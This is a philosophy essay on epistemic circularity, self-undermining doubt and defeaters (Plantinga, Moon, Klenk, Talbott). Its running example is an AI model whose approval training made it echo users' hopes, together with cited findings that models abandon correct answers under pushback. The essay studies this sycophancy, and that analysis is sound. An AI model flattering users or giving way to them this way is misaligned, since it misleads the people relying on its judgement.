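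There is a simpler reason why the naturalist can't fully regain trust in her reasoning. She used it to conclude that her reasoning is unreliable. If she is right, it is unreliable, and if she is wrong, it made a serious mistake on a subject she had thought about carefully. Either way it has a fault, though perhaps a small one, since a person can be wrong about evolution and probability and still see clearly what is in front of her.

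### Can the loop refute a theory?

On another reading, the loop shows that nobody can consistently hold a certain set of beliefs, so anyone who holds them all should give up at least one. C. S. Lewis argued this way against naturalism well before Plantinga. Nathan (1997), in *Naturalism and Self-Defeat*, quotes Lewis's complaint that a theory tracing all thought to irrational causes would be "a proof that there are no such things as proofs".

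The physicist Sean Carroll makes a similar argument about cosmology in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017). If a universe lasts long enough in a state of random motion, particles will occasionally form a brain by chance, with false memories of an ordinary life. In some theories these brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so anyone who accepts such a theory should think they are probably a brain of this kind. But then their memories of telescopes and physics textbooks, which were their grounds for accepting the theory, are probably accidents too. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, because they can't be both true and justifiably believed, and he thinks we should reject them.

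This is sensible when a theory's only support is reasoning that the theory would discredit, and other theories are available. It doesn't show that the theory is false. An accidental brain could follow Carroll's argument and wrongly conclude that it wasn't one. The argument also can't help someone who has taken XX. They may find it unsettling to believe that they took it, but rejecting that belief won't remove the drug from their blood.

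The loop also doesn't show which belief to give up. Suppose someone finds that she can't stably accept naturalism, evolution, Plantinga's estimate of the probability and the claim that such an estimate is a defeater together. Of the four, evolution has the most evidence. The estimate depends on a guess that the content of beliefs probably has no effects, and Merricks could find no plausible principle to support the step from the estimate to a defeater. A naturalist can more easily give up the estimate or the claim that it is a defeater than naturalism or evolution.

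Plantinga may not want the naturalist to use his argument as a reason to change her mind. Reasonable Faith's *Plantinga's EAAN Once More* quotes a letter from the philosopher Andrew Moon, who observes that Plantinga never recommends that she infer that God guided evolution. Moon takes Plantinga to think that she has no rational way to respond, since any inference would use the reasoning she distrusts. Being undecided doesn't help, because Plantinga thinks people with no view about the origin of their faculties have the same defeater. Fitelson and Sober add that believers in God can't answer a total doubt any better. They may trust their reason because they believe God designed it, but they need to trust it already in order to accept that he did.

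### Is there anywhere to come to rest?

If trust neither returns for good nor disappears, the naturalist may keep alternating between trusting their reasoning and doubting it. This fits Hume's account of his own evenings quite well. It is less clear that a rational agent should do the same, because the picture assumes that the agent either trusts its reasoning completely or doesn't trust it at all.

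Suppose that trust comes in degrees from 0 to 1. An agent takes the argument for doubt more seriously the more it trusts its reasoning, and it goes back to full trust if the argument loses all its force. With *d* for the strength of the argument, each trip round the loop changes the agent's trust *t* by the rule

$$t_{\text{new}} = 1 - d\,t_{\text{old}}$$

If the argument is conclusive (*d* = 1), the trust of an agent that starts at 1 alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. If *d* is 0.9, its trust goes from 1 to 0.1, 0.91, 0.18 and 0.84, in smaller and smaller swings around 0.53. In general, the resting point is 1/(1 + *d*), so a weak argument with a *d* of 0.2 leaves trust at about 0.83.

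This is a toy model, and an agent that really doubted its reasoning would have to doubt the arithmetic too. But the rule favoured the idea that trust returns, and a strong argument still left the agent's trust near the middle of the range. The endless swinging happened because trust could take no value between 0 and 1, or because the argument had no weakness, and few philosophical arguments are flawless.

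### Rules that advise against themselves

Rules for handling doubt can lead to a similar loop. Many philosophers think that when two equally competent people disagree, each should move towards the other's view. But equally competent philosophers disagree about this rule too. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the rule and meets an equal who is only 10% confident in it. The rule requires her to lower her confidence to about 50%. If she then disagrees with an equally competent friend about a restaurant bill, the rule seems to support both moving halfway, because that is what it requires, and moving less, because following it has made her doubt it.

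Elga discusses this problem in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), for the rule that people should give ground to their equals when they disagree. He compares the rule to a consumer magazine that reviews both toasters and other consumer magazines. If the magazine recommends one toaster but also recommends following a rival magazine that prefers another, nobody can take all of its advice. Elga concludes that a basic rule for forming beliefs has to exempt itself, so people should give ground to their equals about everything except this rule. He denies that the exemption is arbitrary, because any other basic rule would need it too.

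The exemption makes the advice consistent, but it doesn't make it right. Even a bad rule, such as always believing the most recent speaker, could exempt itself. Calibrationism, the view that an agent's confidence should match its expected reliability, faces the same problem. An agent with reason to think that it judges philosophical questions badly has some reason to distrust its judgement that calibrationism is correct. If it responds by dropping calibrationism and returning to full confidence in everything else, it has treated a new doubt about its judgement as grounds for dismissing the original one.

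### Are debunking arguments self-undermining?

Vavova, Selim Berker, and Arnon Levy and Yair Levy have all argued, in different ways, that people who use evolutionary debunking arguments make this kind of mistake. An argument that evolution discredits our moral beliefs needs a premise about justification, such as that we should give up beliefs that come from an unreliable source. But evolution presumably shaped our sense of what justifies what, as well as our sense of right and wrong. If evolution discredits our sense of right and wrong, it also discredits our sense of what justifies what, and the argument loses a premise it needs.

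Koon first replies that the two cases aren't equally well supported. Researchers have a fairly good idea that moral instincts evolved because they helped our ancestors cooperate, but they know almost nothing about how our standards of justification arose. He doesn't rely on this difference for long, since those standards may turn out to have helped members of a tribe agree with one another, whether or not what they agreed on was true.

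His stronger reply is about a man called Eric, who has just formed opinions on several hard moral questions. Eric then learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all judgements about what people ought to do or believe, without making them feel impaired. He decides to suspend judgement on the moral questions. This seems level-headed, but it relies on a judgement about what he ought to believe, which the drug may also have distorted. If the objection to debunking arguments were sound, Eric could use the same reasoning to keep all his new moral opinions, and those opinions would be safer if the drug affected more of his judgement.

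According to Koon, Eric should suspend judgement about both the moral questions and the principle that led him to doubt his answers to them. He can't be confident that this is the right response either. But losing confidence in the principle doesn't restore any reason to trust his moral opinions. Koon suggests that the evidence about the drug may undermine those opinions without Eric having to accept any argument. If so, it can undermine them even if he can't defend the argument.

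This is convincing about Eric, and it is a further reason to reject the idea that trust simply returns. But Koon has to assume that the imaginary drug leaves people able to learn and remember facts about the drug itself, so that Eric can read the bottle. Without this assumption, it isn't clear that Eric would have evidence of anything. His doubt covers a great deal, but it leaves out the beliefs about the drug that give him grounds for doubting.

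Koon also notes that the objection works only against people who think that facts about justification are independent of human minds. Street, for example, doesn't think this. If standards of justification depend on our own attitudes and practices, it isn't hard to explain how we came to know them. But someone who uses the debunking argument against morality while holding that moral facts and facts about justification are both independent of us does need to explain how we know the facts about justification.

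### What the bakery assistant can stand on

An assistant that learns of its approval training is more like Eric than like Plantinga's naturalist. The developer's page gives it a reason to doubt verdicts that please hopeful owners. To have this reason, the assistant must be able to read a short page of plain English, and nothing on the page suggests that it can't. It can therefore lower its confidence in the plan without losing its grounds for doing so.

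If the model instead reasoned that training shaped its whole network, and so nothing it thinks deserves any trust, it would also have to distrust its reading of the page. It would then have no better reason to doubt its judgment of the bakery plan than to doubt that a year has twelve months. The owner would learn nothing from this doubt, since it would apply equally to every plan she could have shown the model. The page doesn't support such broad doubt anyway, because raters who reward agreement will still mark down bad arithmetic.

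Even the narrow doubt could undermine itself in one way. The owner who pasted in the page may have seemed to want the assistant to reconsider. Yao and colleagues found that models often drop correct answers merely because a user objects, so the assistant's sudden loss of confidence might be another case of agreeing with the user. That possibility gives the assistant little reason to doubt what the page says, which any other reader could confirm. But it does give the assistant reason to question how strongly it reacts, and to ask whether it would have lowered its confidence as much if she had pasted in the page and told it not to worry.

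## Can suspect faculties check and repair themselves?

The bakery assistant can trust its reading of the developer's page, but it still has to decide how far to trust its judgement of business plans. If it went through the plan again or reviewed the verdicts it has given other owners, it would be using the judgement it has reason to doubt. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought such checks useless. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he compared them to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

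### Why every defence is circular somewhere

Epistemic circularity occurs when someone relies on a faculty to support the belief that the same faculty is reliable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, explains how hard this is to avoid. Someone who wants to defend sense perception could point to its record. They check many perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, find that 97% are true, and conclude that sense perception is reliable. But to check whether the goldfinch was there, somebody had to look, either out of the window or at a photograph.

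Less direct defences of the senses have the same problem. One is that our senses help us predict and control events, which would be surprising if they usually misled us. But this defence also relies on the senses, because we use them to check whether our predictions came true.

Anyone who uses these arguments assumes in practice that perception is reliable, because they rely on perception for the premises. But that assumption isn't itself a premise, so the arguments aren't circular in the ordinary sense. Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He finds it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic too, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. He also hasn't ruled out a defence of the senses by pure reason, which Descartes attempted. But that defence would depend on reason, and any defence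 of reason would itself use reasoning.

Checking one faculty against another, such as sight against touch, only postpones circular reasoning, since an agent eventually has no other faculties to check against. The assistant's problem is smaller, because judging business plans isn't a basic source of belief. Anyone can compare its verdicts with what later happened to the businesses, though the assistant can't do that from inside a conversation with one owner.

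### A gauge that confirms itself

Alston doesn't think that epistemic circularity always prevents a belief from being justified. If people can have justified perceptual beliefs before they have shown that perception is reliable, they can use those beliefs as premises and justifiably conclude that it is. Jonathan Vogel invented a case that makes this look too easy, and Titelbaum sets it out step by step in *Tell Me You Love Me*.

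Roxanne believes whatever her car's petrol gauge indicates. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has no reason to think so. Each day she reasons like this:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right on this occasion.

After many days she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Every step is justified under the simplest form of reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But she learned the second step from the gauge and never looked in the tank. A gauge stuck at "half" would have produced the same perfect record. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

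Stewart Cohen argues that this problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. In his example, a father in a shop tells his son that a table is red, and the boy worries that it might be white under red lights. The father answers that the table looks red and is red, so it can't be white under red lights. The visitor to the factory could have dismissed the red lamps in the same way.

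We could avoid this by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it, but that requirement leads to general scepticism, as the demanding principle did. Knowledge of one's own reliability therefore seems either too easy to get or impossible, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no completely satisfactory solution.

One problem with bootstrapping, according to Titelbaum, is that Roxanne can predict that her procedure will never count against the gauge, even if the gauge is unreliable. He calls this a no-lose investigation and argues that no correct theory of justification allows one. In his example, a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man orders him to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The jester's stories all happen to be true, but the king has learned nothing,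 because he would have heard much the same from a jester with no conquests.

### Harmless and harmful circles

Michael Bergmann thinks that some circular reasoning is harmless. He calls it malignant when the person seriously doubts the source they are relying on, or ought to, and benign otherwise. Serious doubt means at least suspending judgement about whether the source is trustworthy. In one of his malignant cases, a juror who doubts a witness called Hank is satisfied on hearing that Hank has claimed to be trustworthy. The juror's doubt had already removed his reason to believe anything Hank said, including that claim.

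In *Against epistemic circularity* (2011), Patrick Bondy objects that doubt doesn't make the difference. Even if the juror has no doubts about Hank and no reason for any, Hank's praise of himself seems to give the juror no extra reason to believe him. Bondy also finds it odd that a sceptic could regain justified beliefs about his own reliability just by reflecting less.

The second point is less troubling for the bakery assistant. Bergmann's definition includes people who *ought* to doubt, and the developer's page would still give the assistant a reason to doubt even if it stopped thinking about the page. So if Bergmann is right, the assistant can't remove the doubt about its verdicts on hopeful owners' plans by judging the same plans again. It may still be able to check its arithmetic by doing the sums twice.

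In a commentary on Bondy's paper, Kevin Delaplante and David Alexander question his judgement about Hank. If a stranger said he was bad at giving directions, we would trust his directions less, so perhaps we should trust them a little more if he said he was good at it.

They are right, but the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose that half of all passers-by give reliable directions, and that 99% of the reliable ones and 90% of the unreliable ones say they are reliable when asked. Because almost everyone makes this claim, hearing it raises the probability that a passer-by is reliable from 50% to only 52%, while hearing him admit that he isn't lowers it to 9%.

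### Trusting oneself by default

If nobody can prove that their faculties are reliable without relying on those faculties, perhaps nobody needs to. Reid held that we know directly, by common sense, that our faculties are reliable. But common sense would then be another faculty, and our only evidence of its reliability would come from common sense itself.

Crispin Wright avoids this by claiming that we have an entitlement to trust our faculties, a right to take something for granted without evidence for it. All inquiry takes something for granted, and an agent that refused to do so could never find anything out. Duncan Pritchard comments that this makes trust sound practical but gives no reason to think our faculties are reliable, so a sceptic could agree that we have to trust them in practice.

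Richard Foley admits in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001) that self-trust involves an element of faith. He thinks it can still be reasonable, though evidence of error can make it unreasonable. He adds that people who trust themselves should also give some trust to others, because others' faculties are much like their own.

These accounts help against the general worry that we can't prove our faculties reliable, but much less against a specific reason for doubt. In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), Wright sets two conditions on such an entitlement. We must have no sufficient reason to believe that the assumption is false, and any attempt to justify it must rest on further assumptions that are no more secure. Alston's rule for perceptual beliefs has a similar exception for people with strong enough reasons to the contrary.

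The bakery assistant assumes that it judges hopeful owners' plans fairly. This assumption may not meet Wright's first condition, and it clearly fails the second, because it could be tested against records of which businesses closed, and those records are far more secure than the assumption. The assistant also assumes that it can follow a sentence of plain English. That assumption meets both conditions, because nothing on the page gives reason to doubt the ability, and any test of it would use sentences that the assistant had to follow.

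### Self-checks that can fail

Titelbaum's principle rules out Roxanne's procedure but not better ones. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends judging a witness's reliability by critically examining the witness's own testimony, provided there is plenty of it. A lying witness who speaks for an hour may contradict himself, which he can't do if he only says "I am reliable".

Similarly, Alvin Goldman suggests that we would notice if our eyesight went wrong at random, because it would give us many inconsistent beliefs. But systematic errors could remain consistent, so, as with the drug XX, the check detects only faults that would change its result.

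The fault that the developer described is of this kind, because it depends on what the user hopes for. Suppose a fresh copy of the assistant reads the same plan from a rival who hopes the bakery will fail. As before, the assistant echoes the user in 40% of cases and is right in 80% of the cases it judges for itself. Suppose also that if it echoes one user about a plan, it would echo the other too. Out of 1,000 plans, the two copies would then disagree about 400 and agree about 600, and they would be right about 480 of the 600. If both copies say yes, we can therefore be 80% confident in the answer instead of 63%, without anyone checking the bakery's accounts.

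In this case a suspect faculty does repair itself, but it corrects only the part of the fault that changing the user reveals. Training might also have made the assistant optimistic about small businesses regardless of who is asking. Both copies would share that optimism, so their agreement would no more support it than a second look at Roxanne's gauge would show that the gauge is accurate.

### Assuming that survival is good

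Some philosophers offer a defence of our moral beliefs that is openly circular. Street had challenged moral realists to explain how evolution could have led us to moral truths that don't depend on us. David Enoch answers in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010) with what philosophers call a third-factor explanation. It connects our moral beliefs with the moral truths through something else, in this case survival:

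1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs about value that helped them to survive.
3. So it pushed them towards beliefs that are at least roughly true.

For example, parents who think it is good to feed their children have more surviving children. If survival is good, feeding children is good insofar as it helps them survive, so the belief is true as well as useful. Selection could produce this belief without responding to moral truths. Enoch admits that some luck remains, because selection happened to favour something good, but this is much less luck than if every moral belief were true by a separate coincidence.

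Street objects that explanations of this sort assume the kind of judgement they are supposed to defend. We think survival is good partly because of evolution. Creatures bred for cruelty could likewise argue that cruelty is at least somewhat good, and that their breeder had therefore pushed them towards the truth.

A defender of Enoch's argument can answer that biologists use their eyes to explain why eyes are reliable, and no one objects. But the biologists' research could have shown that eyesight is unreliable, and in places it did, by revealing the blind spot and many illusions. It is hard to see how Enoch's argument could show anyone that their basic values are wrong, because selection will usually leave creatures approving of whatever it favoured. The argument does show that if our basic values are right, a realist can explain why they match the moral truth, which helps answer the charge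 that realism makes moral knowledge an incredible coincidence. But it doesn't give someone who already doubts those values a reason to trust them.

The bakery assistant could argue in the same way that owners usually know their own trade, that training pushed its verdicts towards what owners think, and that its verdicts are therefore usually right. If nine in ten of the plans that owners submit were sound, an assistant that always approved them would be right nine times in ten. Here the first premise is about businesses, so a researcher with enough records could check it without consulting the assistant.

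### Can reflection correct its own starting points?

Perhaps our evolved starting points matter less than how we have reasoned from them since. William FitzPatrick argues that people can reason about morality by standards that selection didn't set, as they do in mathematics. On his view, people who condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls do so because they see that it is cruel and unjust, and that these features make it wrong.

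McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, replies that moral reflection has to start from some prior sense of what makes acts wrong, and that evolution shaped this sense. FitzPatrick suggests that we can educate our emotions, but we would need to know which education improves them. McKay compares us to a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data. Thinking carefully about the data won't make them accurate, and in ethics there may be no other source of data.

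Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, is equally pessimistic. He compares FitzPatrick to a brain in a vat, fed a seamless illusion, that hopes to discover its condition by thinking hard. He makes an exception for the view that we can sometimes see a moral truth directly, without any evolved feeling in between. But he thinks such insight fits badly with naturalism, so not everyone can appeal to it.

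FitzPatrick objects that his critics assume our moral beliefs are mostly bad, which is the point in dispute. McKay answers that he assumes only that our starting points are probably misleading, and from this he concludes that the beliefs we reach from them probably are too.

But bad data sometimes yield good conclusions. Suppose a scientist takes 101 yes-or-no readings, each with a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the only source of error is a fault in the instrument that makes every reading wrong at once, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. So whether reflection can repair our moral starting points depends on how many errors they contain and how those errors are related.

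Some of those starting points conflict. We feel that our own children matter more than strangers, but we also feel that it is unfair for others to treat us as mattering less. Reflection can expose such a conflict, and may have helped people extend concern beyond their own tribe. But an error shared by all our moral feelings would cause no conflict for reflection to find. McKay's argument works against the claim that reflection makes us independent of evolution, but it doesn't show that reflection never improves anything.

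### Approval that training produced

An agent may approve of its own values because it was trained to. Suppose a developer trains an agent to have certain values and to say, on reflection, that they are good. If the training works, the agent will approve of the values whether or not they are good, so its approval gives the developer no evidence that they are.

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, describes a similar difficulty with what AI systems say about their inner states, and calls it the credibility trap. If developers train a system to deny that it is conscious, its denials may be mere compliance, and the same is true if they train it to claim consciousness or express uncertainty. He concludes that any training on this subject taints the system's reports about it. The paper is mainly about the habit of accepting what AI systems say on most subjects while dismissing what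 they say about having feelings or conscious experience.

The trap also applies to an agent's judgement of its own values, but that judgement can still be useful evidence, especially when it is unfavourable. Suppose an agent would approve of its values 99% of the time if they were good and 97% of the time if they were bad. Its approval is almost no evidence that they are good. But its disapproval would be three times as likely if they were bad, so someone who began with even odds should then think it 75% likely that they are bad.

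Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude. It recognises that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so Anthropic doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. Anthropic also wants to know where Claude disagrees. This is sensible as long as training hasn't rewarded disagreement too. A model that had learned to seem independent, or to please users who wanted it to disagree, might object to good values.

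If an agent examines its own values and finds them admirable, that feeling is also weak evidence that they are, just as a person brought up to prize loyalty learns little from being proud of their loyalty. This doesn't suggest that the values are bad, and other people can still judge the agent's reasons for them.

### Two formal results

Mathematical logic contains an exact limit on how far a system can certify itself. Take a consistent formal system *T* that is strong enough to do basic arithmetic and to express facts about its own proofs, and write □*P* for the statement that *T* proves *P*. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

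$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

where ⊢ means "proves". In words, *T* can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P* anyway. If it could prove this for every statement, it could do so for 0 = 1, and would then prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove that whatever it proves is true. This is no evidence against an agent with a biased history, because the same limit applies to a system that has never made a mistake. An inconsistent system, by contrast, proves every statement, including that everything it proves is true. The theorem is also about proof, and the bakery assistant needs only a reasonable degree of confidence.

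Scott Garrabrant and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result about degrees of confidence in *Logical Induction* (2016). They describe an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as proofs come in. One can think of the probabilities as prices for bets on the statements. The algorithm sets them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The researchers show that such an algorithm comes to trust its own later opinions, roughly in the sense that

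$$P_{\text{now}}(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p) \gtrsim p$$

If the algorithm supposes that it will later be more than 90% confident in a statement φ, it is already at least about 90% confident in φ on that supposition. This guarantee holds only in the long run, so it doesn't ensure that the algorithm's opinions are good on any particular day. It also depends on a supply of proofs, which settle the algorithm's bets by mathematical truth. Approval training settled the bakery assistant's bets by what raters liked, so the result gives the assistant no grounds for the same trust in itself.

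## Does news of a later correction remove the doubt?

On the page that gave the bakery assistant its reason for doubt, the company admits that its ratings rewarded agreement but adds that a later round of training corrected this before release. If the assistant believes the whole page, it might return to 80% confidence that the plan is sound. One could object that the assistant has just learned that it agrees too readily, and that accepting the company's assurance may be another example of this.

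Andrew Moon's *Debunking Morality* uses two factory cases to distinguish two ways that good news can counter a doubt. In one, a widget looks red to a visitor, and the foreman tells him that red light is shining on it. This gives the visitor a defeater for his belief that the widget is red. A trusted friend then explains that the foreman tells every new visitor this story and that it is always false. The friend's explanation is a defeater-defeater, a later reason that cancels an existing defeater.

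In the other case, the friend warns the visitor about the trick before the foreman arrives. When the foreman tells his story, the visitor already knows it is false, so he never has a reason to doubt the colour. The warning is a defeater-deflector, a reason someone already holds that stops a would-be defeater from taking effect.

Deflectors are common in everyday reasoning. Someone who knows only that Alexa is fifteen should doubt that she can solve an advanced calculus problem, but someone who also knows that she is a mathematical genius taking advanced courses at MIT should not. But not every belief can serve as a deflector. If people could deflect a doubt about their faculties with the belief that those faculties are reliable, they could never have such a doubt. Moon notes that Plantinga admits he has no complete rule for which beliefs can be deflectors.

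In the factory case, the timing of the friend's remark makes little difference, because the visitor ends up with the same information and may believe the widget is red either way. Moon thinks timing can matter much more when the doubt is about one's own mind.

### Before the pill and after it

Moon returns to the drug XX, which ruins the faculties of 95% of the people who take it and leaves the rest unharmed. In his first version, a scientist you know to be trustworthy tells you that you are immune, and then you take the drug. Moon thinks you never acquire a reason to doubt your faculties. You had none beforehand, you gain none by taking a drug you know can't affect you, and you gain none later as long as you remember that you are immune.

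Moon agrees with Plantinga that the same news would not remove the doubt if you heard it two hours after taking the drug. By then you would already have reason to distrust your hearing, memory and judgement of who is trustworthy, and you would need all three to use what the scientist told you.

One possible explanation is that a deflector must not come from the faculty in doubt. Moon tests this with another drug, YY, which ruins only colour vision. You are in a room of objects that could be any colour, such as plastic bowls, and you have decided that the wall is red and one bowl is white. Then a reliable friend tells you that your dinner contained YY. You can't reply that the wall looks red and is red, so your colour vision must be fine. But you could set the doubt aside if a scientist had told you that morning that YY doesn't affect you, because you didn't learn this through colour vision.

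The explanation fits both YY cases, but Moon rejects it because of XX. XX puts every faculty in doubt, so the explanation implies that no belief could protect you from it. Yet the early news seems to protect you.

One could keep most of the rule by also considering when each belief was formed. You formed your beliefs about the wall and the bowl after the drugged dinner, but you learned before taking XX that you were immune to it. Under the revised rule, a deflector would have to come from a faculty that the damage doesn't affect, or from a time before the damage.

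### Remembering when one was told

Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, objects that even early news isn't safe, because by the time you need it, it is a memory, and XX can ruin memories. You have to remember both that you are immune and that you learned this before taking the drug. Klenk calls a belief with this history "time-stamped", but the belief itself doesn't show when you learned it.

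Klenk imagines two people who have taken the drug XX. One is immune and the other, Bert, is not. Bert vividly remembers a scientist telling him a week earlier that he was immune. This never happened, but the memory feels to Bert exactly as the true memory feels to the immune person. If what people may believe depends only on what they can tell from the inside, either both may trust their memory or neither may. Klenk concludes that neither may, and that people who haven't taken the drug should decide which of the users' beliefs to trust.

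He adds that anyone who has taken XX would badly want to have heard the good news in time, which makes it easier to believe that they did. Such memories can also change as people repeatedly recall them.

Moon is unsure about a variation in which you wake the next morning and remember the drug before you remember your immunity. He is inclined to say that the immunity still protects you, but also that by the time you remember it, you already have reason to doubt it. It is hard to believe that the order in which you remember two facts decides whether you may trust your mind. This suggests that something other than timing explains why early news seems better.

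Klenk sees one way to save Moon's verdict, which is to accept externalism about defeaters. On this view, whether a doubt has force can depend on facts that the person can't check, such as whether they really are immune. The immune person then has a deflector, but Bert doesn't. Like the right-reasons view, externalism gives the correct verdict on both people but doesn't help either of them find out whether he is the immune one.

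### The doctor's telephone call

William Talbott thinks that late news can help too. He and Plantinga argued over an example Plantinga calls the "tardy revelation". In Plantinga's version, you come to believe that you have taken XX, and later it seems to you that your doctor phones to say you are immune. In *The illusion of defeat*, Talbott (2002) jokes that if a drug made people hallucinate such calls, doctors would presumably tell them some other way. His point seems to be that a call is good evidence unless the people harmed by the drug often imagine one.

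According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Naturalism Defeated*, Talbott accuses Plantinga of praising a "cognitive rigidity" that is far from desirable. He sees no objectionable circularity in using our faculties to judge, on all the available evidence, that they are reliable, provided we have no other basis for judging them unreliable. The bakery assistant can't use this defence as it stands, because the company's page gives it such a basis.

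Plantinga replies by asking what an outsider should believe on learning that Sam has taken XX, and that it later seemed to Sam that his doctor called with the good news. Plantinga thinks the outsider should still withhold judgement about whether Sam's faculties are reliable, so Sam should do the same. He grants that people in Sam's position would go on trusting themselves, since they could hardly do anything else, but he is asking what they would believe if only the truth-seeking part of their minds were at work.

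However, looking at the case from outside doesn't clearly favour Plantinga. Out of 1,000 people who take XX, 50 are immune, and doctors might reach 45 of them by telephone. If 2% of the 950 damaged people imagine a similar call, there are 19 false calls, and someone who reports a call has a 45 in 64 (about 70%) chance of being immune. If 20% imagine one, there are 190 false calls, and the chance is only about 19%. The call may not be enough for us to trust Sam fully, but it can raise his chance of being immune well above 5%.

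The same calculation applies to Klenk's objection if we replace the call with a memory of hearing the news before the pill. Klenk shows that a damaged person could have such a memory, but its value as evidence depends on how many damaged people have one. Early news is therefore less safe than Moon suggests, and late news can still reduce the doubt. In both cases we need to ask how likely someone would be to have the same impression if the good news were false.

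In another of Talbott's examples, twenty scientists take XX, each believing that exactly one of them is immune. They have heard that those without immunity will act as if they were training pink elephants. One scientist, Helen, notices that she sees no elephants and still seems to know her chemistry, while the others seem to see elephants. Talbott thinks this could show her that she is the immune one.

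Plantinga answers that Helen has taken XX, so we can't trust her apparent memory of the story about the elephants. This is fair if we have only her word for how the drug works. But if we had read the laboratory's records of what XX does, and then learned that Helen saw no elephants, we would have excellent evidence that she was immune. A self-check can therefore be strong evidence if we learned the fault's symptoms from a source the fault can't have affected.

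Outsiders can also watch how the person behaves. Merricks imagines living and working with someone who has taken such a drug but seems well, and he thinks we would conclude that this person had escaped its likely effects. Nunley (2005), in *A Defense of Alvin Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, reports Plantinga's reply that the person himself has no such outside view and must use the faculties in question. Nunley adds that circular evidence may at most keep a belief from being defeated, and can't rescue it afterwards. This restriction would exclude an assistant's own approval as its only reason for believing news of its correction, but it would not exclude records or other people's observations.

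### An agent that was never unshaped

People who take XX can at least look back to a time before the drug, but Klenk points out that there is no such time in the case of evolution. If human moral judgement is faulty, nobody acquired the fault on a particular day, so nobody could have received good news about it beforehand.

A trained assistant is in much the same position. Approval training changed its existing network, including the parts that store what it had learned from text. The assistant has no memory from an earlier, unaffected self to consult. A developer could train it to believe, before any user pasted in bad news, that a correction had worked. But training could produce this belief just as easily if the correction had failed.

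Such an agent therefore always learns of a correction late. Late news can still be grounds for trust, as another of Talbott's examples shows. If it couldn't, no developer could ever reassure a model, however thorough the repair. In the example, a man learns that he was exposed to ZZ, a substance that destroys all of a person's faculties, but that he and all the other children in the world received a cure. Any harm would have come long before the news, but Plantinga agrees that the man has no reason to doubt his faculties, because he learns "in one breath" of the danger and of the cure that prevented it. Plantinga calls this a limiting case of a deflector.

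Plantinga uses the example to explain why evolution is different. The naturalist learns that reliable faculties were unlikely, but not that anything later corrected them. The bakery assistant reads about its fault and the correction on the same page, so in this respect it resembles the man exposed to ZZ.

The two cases are only partly alike, however. The man believes the whole story, including that the cure prevented the damage. The company's page describes a fault that did occur and a later attempt to remove it, so the assistant still has to judge how likely it is that the attempt worked.

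Klenk's further worry about morality doesn't apply to the assistant. The scientist in Moon's cases can give useful advice because he hasn't taken the pill, but every human moral expert is a product of evolution. Klenk compares an individual fault to the effect of the miracle berry, which makes sour food taste sweet. Someone who has just eaten one can't distinguish sugar from powdered lemon juice, but a friend who hasn't eaten one can. The owner and her accountant are in the friend's position, because neither went through the assistant's training.

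### Can the assistant believe the good news?

The fault on the company's page is more like the effect of YY than of XX, because it concerns agreement with users rather than the ability to read. A person whose colour vision is in doubt can still listen to a scientist who says that it is fine, whether the scientist says so before or after the drugged dinner. Klenk thinks this distinction between local and global damage matters more than timing. His example is someone who got all their beliefs about witches from a superstitious book of 1486. They can correct those beliefs by asking a historian, because the book didn't damage their ability to understand the answer.

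The assistant can take in the news of the repair, but deciding how far to believe it is harder, partly because the bad news and the good news come from the same company. If the assistant accepts that the ratings rewarded agreement but dismisses the statement that later training corrected this, it needs a reason for treating the two claims differently. It also can't reject the whole page and keep the doubt that rests on it, although it could have other grounds for doubt, such as research on similar models.

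Even if the company is completely honest, there is good reason to treat its statement about what it rewarded differently from its statement that later training removed the effects. The company chose what to reward and can look it up. The second statement is about how the model now behaves with all sorts of people and on all sorts of topics, so an engineer could know exactly what went wrong and still be mistaken about whether she had fixed it.

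The company also has an interest in reporting success, because announcing a repair helps to sell the product. It has little reason to invent a fault, since admitting one is embarrassing. How strongly the announcement suggests that the repair worked depends on how often a company would make it after a failed repair, whether through dishonesty or because its tests missed the problem.

For example, suppose that 60% of such repairs work. Companies announce success after 95% of the repairs that work and after 60% of those that don't. (These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.) Once the company has announced success, the chance that the repair worked is

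$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.57}{0.81} \approx 0.70$$

The announcement has raised the chance that the repair worked by 10 points. If companies announced success equally often after successful and failed repairs, the chance would stay at 60%. If penalties for false announcements were heavy enough that companies made them after only 10% of failed repairs, it would rise to about 93%. So the company's interest makes its assurance weaker evidence, but not worthless, and penalties for false claims can restore much of its value.

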